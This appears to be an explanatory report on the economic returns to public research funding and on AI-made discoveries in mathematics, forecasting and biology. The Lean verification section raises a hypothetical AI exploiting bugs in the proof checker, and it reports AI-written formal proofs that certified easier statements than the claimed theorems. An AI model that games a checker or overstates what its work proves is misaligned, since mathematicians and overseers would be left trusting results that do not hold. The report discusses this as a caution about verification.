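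*The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of the benefits abroad. It traces the effects of American research budgets on productivity in 69 other countries between 1980 and 2019. Foreign productivity rose gradually for about 12 years after a budget increase, mostly because of non-defence research. Poorer countries gained the most, probably in part by importing better machines and medicines. Counting these gains roughly doubles the return on non-defence R&D. The case for more of this spending is therefore strong for the world as a whole, but weaker for American taxpayers, who pay the full cost and get about half of the benefit.

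The return on all R&D is also a check on the estimates for public R&D. Companies have paid for 54 percent of American R&D since 1947, and an earlier study put the social return on private R&D at 55 percent. If the average for all R&D is 67 percent, the government's share must have returned about 81 percent. That is well above the private figure but less than half of 171 percent. The two are compatible only if defence R&D returned much less than non-defence R&D, at about 10 percent:

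0.541 × 55% + 0.203 × 171% + 0.256 × 10% ≈ 67%

The three weights are the shares of private, non-defence and defence R&D in total spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that the calculation is rough, since the three estimates come from different methods and the shares have changed a great deal. But it suggests their result is not absurdly high.

### From past returns to the next dollar

None of these studies measures the return on basic research alone. In the non-defence budget increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens study, at most 32 cents of each extra dollar went to basic research and 20 cents to applied research, and most of the rest went to development. We can't tell from the data whether the return on basic research is higher or lower than the average. It may be higher, as Nelson's argument about spillovers implies, or it may be lower within 15 years, because basic research usually takes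 longer to be put to use.

Jones and Summers also calculate an average over all spending, which is likely to be higher than the return on the next dollar. The ideas production function from the first section gives a sense of how much higher. There, 1 percent more research effort raises growth by only λ percent, and the resulting gain fades at β times the growth rate. With the invented values used earlier, λ = 0.75 and β = 3, the gain fades by 5.4 percent a year. The benefit of an additional dollar is then

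0.75 × 0.018 / ((0.05 + 0.054) × 0.027) = $4.80

This is a little over a third of the $13.30 average, before correcting for delays or equipment, but it would still be an excellent investment.

Fieldhouse and Mertens come closer to measuring the return on additional dollars because they study changes in budgets. But their estimate is for dollars Congress added when R&D capital averaged 6 percent of GDP. In their formula, doubling that to 12 percent would cut the return from 183 percent to about 92 percent. A sudden increase might return even less, because training scientists takes years and some of the money would go to higher pay for existing ones.

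Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates are averages over roughly 75 years, during which NASA landed people on the moon and the NIH grew from a small agency into the largest funder of medical research. They warn that future returns may differ, and cite evidence that research has become less productive in recent decades. The decline could mean that good ideas are now more expensive to find. It could also be partly because the government has paid for a smaller share of research, in which case the return on restoring public funding might still be high.

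There is even less historical evidence on the effects of deep cuts to civilian science. When Congress reduced deficits in 1988, in the 1990s and between 2011 and 2013, most of the R&D cuts fell on defence. Non-defence R&D grew in the first two periods and fell only modestly in the third. If a cut had the opposite effect of an increase, it would reduce productivity slowly, and most of the damage would come after the politicians responsible had left office. The damage could also be greater, because a laboratory that closes loses staff and specialised skills that later funding may not bring back.

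## What happens to discovery when research grants grow or shrink

Economists cannot tell from national productivity figures which discoveries a bigger research budget paid for or a smaller one would have prevented, so some have followed grants to the papers, patents, drugs and companies that came out of them. This method misses any benefit they cannot trace.

### Extra NIH grants and company patents

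In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) asked whether drug and biotechnology companies patent more when the NIH spends more on a subject. The NIH may favour subjects that are about to progress rapidly anyway, so they used grants decided by luck, which arise from the way the agency ranks applications.

About 180 committees, each covering one scientific subject, score applications for NIH grants. Each NIH institute, which typically covers one group of diseases, then merges the rankings from many committees into a single list and funds projects from the top until its money runs out. Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on either side of this funding cutoff and assumed that each had an even chance of being funded. If ten of those 50 applications were about signalling in cancer cells, the expected number funded would be five.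 If seven were funded, the subject received two more grants than expected, by luck, worth about $3.2 million at an average of $1.6 million each.

The windfalls do seem to have been due to luck. A subject's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the next, and among funded projects near the funding cutoff, rank did not predict how many papers or patents a project produced.

They then linked about 153,000 grants from 1980 to 2005 to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to company patents that cited them or similar work. An extra $10 million for a subject led to 2.7 more company patents, roughly one for every two or three grants. The count includes patents in the same area that do not cite NIH research, so the effect would be zero if public money had only replaced research that companies were going to do anyway. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence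 interval from about 0 to 5.3. A comparison that uses all changes in funding, not only those due to luck, gives a much more precise estimate of 3.2, but part of that could reflect the NIH's skill at picking promising subjects.

More than half of the extra patents were mainly about diseases outside the funding institute's area, much as Richard Nelson's argument about spillovers would lead us to expect. Basic and applied grants led to patents about equally often, according to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), a news report on a related study by three of the same economists. The economy-wide studies could not separate basic research from other research, so this finding is evidence that basic research also has practical benefits, at least in medicine.

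Few of these patents lead to a medicine. Even after 20 years, patents on approved drugs had cited research from fewer than 5 percent of NIH grants. An approved drug has about eight patents on average, and if each gets equal credit, the NIH spent roughly $1.5 billion for each additional drug. Average lifetime sales were $3.47 billion, or $2.34 per dollar of grants. That is not a rate of return, because companies pay for trials and factories out of those sales. Patients may gain far more from a drug than it costs, and the calculation ignores better treatments that nobody patents.

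### Small grants to small companies

The Small Business Innovation Research programme gives federal money to companies with fewer than 500 employees that are developing new technology. It is far from basic research, but it offers an unusually clear comparison between small and large grants. Department of Energy officials rank the companies in each competition without knowing how many will win. Each competition has, on average, 11 applicants and one or two winners. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies ranked just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it, and found that an early award roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital.

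Her later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019), uses data on more than 4,500 companies. An award of up to $150,000 raised a company's patents, weighted by how often they were cited, by about 250 percent from an average of 12. It also raised employment by 19 percent and revenue by 15 percent. Winners could then apply for a second award of up to $1 million, which only doubled their patents from an average of 20. The small award therefore produced about 20 extra weighted patents per $100,000, and the large one about two.

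Even the figure of two may be too high, because so few companies competed for each $1 million award that Howell could not limit the comparison to near-winners, and the winners may simply have been better companies. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER overview of her research, she attributes the weak result partly to rules that denied the larger award to companies that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. Almost 40 percent of the companies that won the small award never applied for the large one, and a disproportionate number of these had already attracted venture capital.

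The small award helped young companies most, and its effect on patents fell by 20 percent for each award a company had won before. It probably helped because these companies lacked cash. In a similar European programme, Santoleri and colleagues found that companies that received an official "quality stamp" but no money did not improve. Grants to companies that can already raise money are more likely to replace private spending, and Howell sees signs of this among the larger companies that win repeatedly.

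### Researchers who lost federal money

Babina, He and colleagues (2023) found in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* that funding cuts do not simply reduce discoveries. They had records of everyone paid from any research grant at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, and matched about 18,000 people to tax records, patents and biomedical papers. They then identified narrow fields, such as research on cardiovascular disease, in which federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40 percent, and compared researchers in those fields with those whose fields never had such a fall.

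After a funding cut, the affected researchers published about 15 percent fewer papers, and the drop was mostly in more basic and more cited work. The researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80 percent of the average rate, with the largest effect among graduate students and recent PhDs, but their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled.

Babina and colleagues attribute the extra patents to a shift from federal to private funding. Private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that had any, so total funding fell by only 14 percent. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, while corporate contracts often give the sponsor broad rights. When a company owned one of these researchers' patents, that company had funded the research in over 40 percent of cases, compared with 1.6 percent expected by chance.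 The extra patents also tended to be cited less and have narrower uses.

This result and the NIH study's finding that more public money led to more patents can both hold, because the two studies counted different patents. The NIH study counted patents by companies that had read the published research, while Babina and colleagues counted patents by the researchers themselves. A cut can therefore increase patenting inside universities while reducing the open science that companies' patents rely on. The number of university patents is thus a bad measure of whether a cut has done harm.

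Their results probably understate the damage from cutting all of science at once. A researcher whose own field loses money can turn to companies or other federal programmes, but far more researchers would apply to those sources if every field lost money together.

The closest the United States has come to a broad and lasting cut was in the 1970s, when the military withdrew from university research under political pressure. Gross and colleagues, in *Retreating from Science*, report that its funding for this research fell by nearly two-thirds and never fully recovered. Universities had fewer scientists, produced fewer new PhDs and did less research. Young scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry. Some of them patented more, as in the later study, but overall there seems to have been less science-based innovation in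 the affected technologies. The military also lost out, because fewer PhDs joined the defence industry.

### The drugs a smaller NIH might have missed

In 2025, when the White House proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40 percent, Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat examined in *Science* what such a cut would have done in the past. They used the agency's own priority rankings to identify the bottom 40 percent of its grants from 1980 to 2007, then checked whether these "at-risk" grants were connected to any of the 557 drugs that regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. The results are reported in MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

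| Link between a drug's patents and the NIH | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge an NIH grant | 40 | 7% |
| Acknowledge an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| Cite a paper with NIH funding | 331 | 59% |
| Cite a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |

News reports mostly led with the 51 percent, but this does not mean that half of the drugs would not exist. Patents cite research for many reasons, some of them legal. They also cite a lot of it. If 40 percent of NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants, and a drug's patents cited just four NIH-funded papers, the chance that at least one was at risk would be

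1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%

Among drugs that cite any NIH-funded paper, the actual share is 286 out of 331, or 86 percent. The 51 percent therefore mainly shows that drug developers draw on a lot of public research. The 12 percent is a better guide to how many drugs relied heavily on at-risk grants, although the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary.

Of the 40 drugs directly linked to a grant, 14 were linked to an at-risk one. That is 35 percent, not much less than the at-risk grants' 40 percent share of the total. Clancy, a co-author, writes in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they also found no evidence of lower quality in the at-risk group. Fourteen drugs is a small sample, but it suggests that the NIH's lower-ranked projects were nearly as useful as its higher-ranked ones, and so that the return on the last dollars spent was not much below the average.

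The study cannot show what would have happened without the grants. Some scientists would have found other money, and others might have made the same discoveries later. According to Ars Technica's *Study: Planned budget cuts would hurt drug development badly*, the economists also had to assume that every NIH institute would lose the same share of its budget. They did not try to value what the government or taxpayers would have done with the savings.

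Other gaps make the estimate too low. The data leave out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological medicines, medical devices, and surgical techniques. They also leave out the work of scientists who would never have had a career without a grant, and discoveries that mattered only through later research. For example, the Good Science Project points out that the first treatment based on CRISPR does not cite the early work on odd bacterial DNA. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech, in *'Alternative history' of the NIH* (2025), that people should take the analysis "seriously, even if they don't take it literally."

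### The cancellations of 2025 and 2026

Congress did not adopt the 40 percent cut, but the administration cancelled or froze many grants that the agencies had already approved. Totals vary widely and depend on whether they include money that scientists had already spent and grants that courts later restored. ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) cites reports that the NIH had terminated more than 2,100 grants, worth about $9.5 billion, by May 2025. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the NIH and NSF cut or froze over $3 billion in grants in 2025.

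The harm to laboratories outlasted many of the cancellations. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers by the news outlet STAT, only 35 percent of those whose grants the government had cut or delayed had all their money back by the end of 2025, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, nevertheless judged the harm from funding delays much smaller than feared.

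A change in how the NIH pays for grants may have mattered as much as the cancellations. According to an anonymous source in Moynihan's *Alert: The Trump administration is quietly slashing new NIH grant awards*, the agency suddenly began paying for several years of a grant at once, which sharply reduced the number of new grants without any cut to the budget. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and starts 40 five-year grants every year, each costing $500,000 a year. It spends $80 million a year on older grants and $20 million on new ones. If it must now pay the full $2.5 million for each new grant upfront, it can afford only eight in the first year. The number recovers as the old grants end, but over five years the agency starts 120 grants instead of 200.

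These figures are about money, and it is too early to measure lost discoveries. Azoulay expects today's cuts to start affecting new drugs in roughly 15 years. His study of smaller NIH budgets is also an imperfect guide to these cancellations, because it removed the projects that reviewers had ranked lowest, while the administration chose many of the grants to cancel by subject.

### People, projects and chosen subjects

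In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH for money for three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway, and by 1984 it was working. When he applied again, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

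*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit. A typical NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years and is hard to renew if the project fails. Howard Hughes funds scientists rather than specific projects and lets them change direction. It appoints them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time, and usually renews them at least once. Scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for another source.

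One study compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, because the investigators were already exceptional scientists when they were appointed. Relative to that group, appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also moved into newer topics, and they published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones.

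These scientists published 35 percent more flops but also 39 percent more papers, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed. This weakens Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's argument that the flops are a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks and were not just rising stars.

Selection is the larger problem, because Howard Hughes did not choose its investigators at random, and its committees may have recognised promise that prizes and past citations do not capture. The investigators may also have gained from extra money, or from a prestigious title that attracts citations and good students. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) say it is unclear how much of the result comes from selection and how much from longer grants or the institute's patience with early results. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps "too good to be true" and doubts that a system designed for a small elite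 would work for everyone.

There is better evidence that the NIH discourages risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) used four measures of how risky funded projects were, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. By all four, the NIH was markedly less likely to renew riskier grants, and the penalty was largest for new investigators. Scientists who know this have a good reason to propose safer projects.

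Governments can also choose which subjects to fund, as the White House wants to do with AI for science. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction takes a lot of money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reports from an earlier draft that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in practice, took about $1 million more a year, or four times the usual funding, which could have supported four scientists working in their own directions.

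Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. But a government that announces a new priority should expect to pay extra for it and have a good reason to think the subject is worth more than what the scientists it attracts were already studying.

The US Air Force has tested a looser approach with small companies. Its conventional competitions specified exactly what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In 2018, it also began to run open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and three co-authors found that winning an open competition led to more patents, more venture capital and more use of the technology by the military. Winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on any of these. The open competitions attracted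 newer companies, but this does not fully explain the difference, because open competitions also worked better among companies that entered both kinds.

### How much depends on the money

In her NBER overview, Howell concludes from studies like these that a programme's design appears to matter more than the amount it spends. This fits the evidence on small companies, where $150,000 at the right moment did more than $1 million later. Her conclusion is harder to apply to universities. Babina and colleagues found that researchers' output of papers fell by about as much as their total funding, and that part of the harm came from replacing federal money with corporate money, a shift that no change to federal grant rules would prevent.

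For university science, the effect of the amount of grant funding is better established, but the effect of the grant rules might be larger. In the NIH patent study, 10 percent more funding for a subject raised company patents in that area by about 4.4 percent. If only a quarter of the Howard Hughes gain in top papers came from its rules, those rules would still have produced 24 percent more top papers. At the NIH study's rate, a 24 percent increase in patents would take about 55 percent more funding. Patents and top papers are different outcomes, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much a good reform might achieve, but it is enough to justify the randomised trials of grant rules that Kratsios suggests.

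When funding is cut, it is also hard to separate the effect of having less money from the effect of the rules attached to it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute encourages ambitious research by promising scientists that an early failure will not close their laboratories. A government that cancels approved grants halfway through teaches scientists that their funding is not secure, even if it later restores the money.

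## What AI has discovered so far

Economists can follow research grants over decades, but general AI models have been making notable discoveries for less than a year, so the evidence on what AI has done for science is mostly a list of individual results. That list omits most failed attempts, as do the lists of lucky findings that supporters of public funding cite. It also mixes results that a computer can confirm in a day with ones that need a long clinical trial, and AI's record is much better where results can be checked quickly.

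### How a computer checks a proof

Claims are easiest to check in mathematics, but people have still made false ones. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had actually found ten existing papers with the answers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation."

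An AI proof can also be new but wrong, and a referee may need months to find the mistake. AI companies deal with this mainly by using Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A Lean proof has to spell out every definition and every step, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Few mathematicians used to write proofs this way, because it took so long. AI now does most of the writing, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a frontier model check their own papers.

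Lean proofs usually build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and proven theorems that volunteers and researchers began in 2017. Mathlib has over a million lines of code, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. AI mathematics relies on it much as AlphaFold relied on the Protein Data Bank.

"Checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), recommends testing AI-written code before trusting it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists his four questions:

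- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means?
- Does the code run without errors?
- Does it prove that statement, and not an easier one?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage by Buzzard that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything.

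The proof checker Lean has had bugs that allowed a proof of 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses. So far, nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but several results without one have failed, including three OpenAI papers with a sign error.

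### From one problem to hundreds

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that AI was producing some publishable mathematics but no world-beating breakthrough. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Fields medalist Tim Gowers called the result a milestone in AI mathematics, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

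Results then came faster. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented results on ten long-standing problems, in fields from geometry to quantum complexity. In September, a newer model, which OpenAI had begun training only on August 28, resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations that describe fluid flow. By September 21, the model had also settled more than 100 other open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6, the company released several hundred results at once, with counts ranging from 372 to 722.

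People did little of the work on most of these results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For the August results, people and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs.

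The marginal cost of these discoveries was low. OpenAI said in its August announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the computing needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but the programmer Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each. Either way, the figure is less than a PhD student earns in a month. It excludes the cost of training the model, and Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. In October, the company published figures on how many problems it had attempted.

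### The Unique Games Conjecture

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find even a bad solution to certain puzzles.

In one colouring problem, every point in a network needs one of 1,000 colours, and each link has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules to every other point, and starting again with another colour if that fails.

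Now suppose the best colouring obeys only 99 percent of the rules. A wrong rule anywhere in the network can then lead you to a wrong colour. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, finding a colouring that obeys even 1 percent of the rules is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

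The conjecture matters because it has implications for more useful problems. For example, a method from the 1990s splits any network into two groups with at least 87.8 percent of the maximum possible number of links between them. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more than 87.8 percent is NP-hard, so researchers can stop looking for a fast way to do it.

The proof has a Lean certificate, but almost nobody understood it when it appeared. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read it on the first night. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help." She also found that the proof used a bizarre new code, unlike those experts had been using. The idea therefore seems to be original rather than a rearrangement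 of familiar arguments.

Human experts were close behind on related questions. As rumours of OpenAI's proof spread in September, three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes. The actual number is 78,498, so the estimate is 129 too high.

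The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Up to a million, the error is 129, well below the square root, which is 1,000. Up to a trillion, the error is 38,263 and the square root is a million. Counting can't prove that this pattern continues forever. Riemann's own version concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the primes. He thought that all the points where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

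In October 2026, mathematicians learned that AI had proved a weaker version, in which the zeros may be up to 3/8 away from that line. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. According to Huxiu, he had worked with Claude for months and chose the general direction, while Claude contributed a crucial chain of steps. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long.

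The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Each of Buzzard's four questions had a good answer:

- The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people ran the code without errors and got the same result.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's version.
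- Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Claude wrote one of the checkers, but the others gave the same result. Claude's checker and one other come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

People will need much longer to understand the proof than computers needed to check it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them should require new ideas, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in an interview quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is still too long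 and rough for anyone to know how widely its ideas will apply.

Alessandro Masullo may also have come close without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released Masullo's draft proof of more than 900 pages, which Masullo had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Readers using AI soon reported problems in it, according to Torres. If Masullo can fix them, AI will have sped up this discovery by only a few months.

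### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. Two calculations on a square table of numbers illustrate this. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, and the only difference is that the determinant subtracts half of them.

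The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant of a table with n rows in about n³ steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. With 50 rows, that is 125,000 steps for the determinant and about a quadrillion for the permanent. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using addition and multiplication could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰.

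The two companies' models proved it. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

exp(c·(ln n)^(4/3)) = n^(c·(ln n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The exponent on the right keeps rising as n grows, so the formula eventually overtakes every fixed power. But it rises very slowly. If c were 1, the exponent would be only 2.4 for a table with a million rows. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both leave a vast gap below 2ⁿ, so they settle the question of principle without saying how hard the permanent really is.

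Both proofs come with Lean code. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that mathematicians developed for this kind of problem. Many people saw the conjecture as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP, which would settle the most famous question in computer science, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP by only one percentage point, from 95 to 96 percent.

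The two companies' methods look similar, and they announced the same theorem on the same day. Duplication like this is why, in the ideas production function, doubling research effort may speed up discovery by less than a factor of two. Effort was also duplicated on Navier–Stokes, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on when OpenAI announced its solution. Alpöge and Buckmaster later published a stronger result.

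### What the proofs are good for

Some of the new theorems are about practical tasks but have no practical effect. One October result gives a faster way to multiply very large numbers, breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. It reduces the time from proportional to n log n to roughly n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For numbers with a billion digits, the saving would be less than one part in a trillion. Another AI proof settled a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped pose in 2009. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out a class of speed-ups that most experts did not expect, and that it does not change how anyone builds the machines.

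Hundreds of solved problems in mathematics are not equivalent to hundreds of new medicines or materials, because much pure mathematics is useless for a long time. It can still become useful later, as Riemann's geometry did when Einstein needed it, so a lack of immediate use is not a reason to dismiss the results.

Researchers outside the AI companies have begun to make discoveries of the same kind. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and that they verified and simplified the argument. This is probably a better sign of what frontier AI will do for ordinary scientists than the companies' announcements, because the three got a major result without needing Anthropic's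 or OpenAI's staff.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasts are also easy to check, because the weather arrives within days and public agencies already measure it. Traditional forecasting programs use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, a specialised AI, instead learned from decades of weather data and records of thousands of storms. Governments had paid to collect most of this data. The model produces many possible outcomes for each storm, so forecasters can see how uncertain its path is.

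The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to September 6. Its five-day errors were up to 30 percent smaller, and it predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts. If the official five-day forecast missed a storm's position by 200 miles, an error 30 percent smaller would be 140 miles, which could change which towns need to evacuate.

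AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The centre ranks it among its best tools but still leaves the final forecast to people. One season provides a limited number of storms to test it on, and a model that learns from past storms could do badly on one unlike any before it. Still, this model, which is not a chatbot, has brought a real improvement that anyone can verify.

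### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

Proteins are built from small molecules called amino acids. Biologists usually know the order of a protein's amino acids because reading DNA is cheap. But finding its folded shape, which largely determines what the protein does, can take months or years in a laboratory.

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for similar proteins in other species. If the 85th amino acid tends to change whenever the 20th does in these relatives, the two probably touch in the folded protein, so a change in one requires a matching change in the other. A neural network combines many such clues to estimate how the parts of the chain are arranged relative to one another. Another part of the program turns these estimates into positions in space, and AlphaFold repeats the process several times to refine the shape. It also estimates how accurate each part of the shape is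 likely to be.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold in 2020 in a regular competition for predicting protein shapes, whose organisers kept the measured shapes secret. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind has since published predictions for over 200 million proteins.

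AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, which began in 1971 at a US government laboratory. The archive's managers usually estimate that measuring one structure costs about $100,000, which puts the total at about $17 billion. Laboratories had therefore spent about $500,000 on the data for every dollar DeepMind spent on the final training run. That ratio overstates the archive's contribution a little, since scientists also measured the structures for their own research and would have wanted most of them without AlphaFold. Most of the expense is in the experiments, and running the American part of the archive costs only several million dollars a year.

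The archive was valuable long before AI. *How Structural Biologists and the Protein Data Bank Contributed to Recent FDA New Drug Approvals* (Westbrook and Burley, 2019) found relevant structures in it for 88 percent of the 210 new drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2016. As with patents that cite NIH research, this does not mean the drugs depended on the archive.

AlphaFold's effect on research is harder to measure. The Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies science policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may exist because energetic laboratories adopt new tools first. Still, the increase suggests that good predictions made experiments more productive rather than replacing them. Biologists often use a predicted shape to make sense of unclear measurements.

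*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared the predictions with careful measurements and reports serious errors in about a tenth of even the most confident parts. AlphaFold 2 also predicts a single fixed shape, while many proteins work by changing shape. A protein's shape also does not show whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

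### New materials on paper and in the laboratory

GNoME, another specialised DeepMind system, looks for new crystals. It takes known crystals, swaps some of their elements, and predicts whether the new crystal would be stable, meaning it would not tend to break down into other compounds. Conventional physics calculations then check the best candidates, and GNoME learns from the results. It started from public databases, including the government-funded Materials Project.

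Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which they considered the most stable. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. That is good evidence that the predictions are often right, but 736 is equal to only about 0.2 percent of the number in the most stable group.

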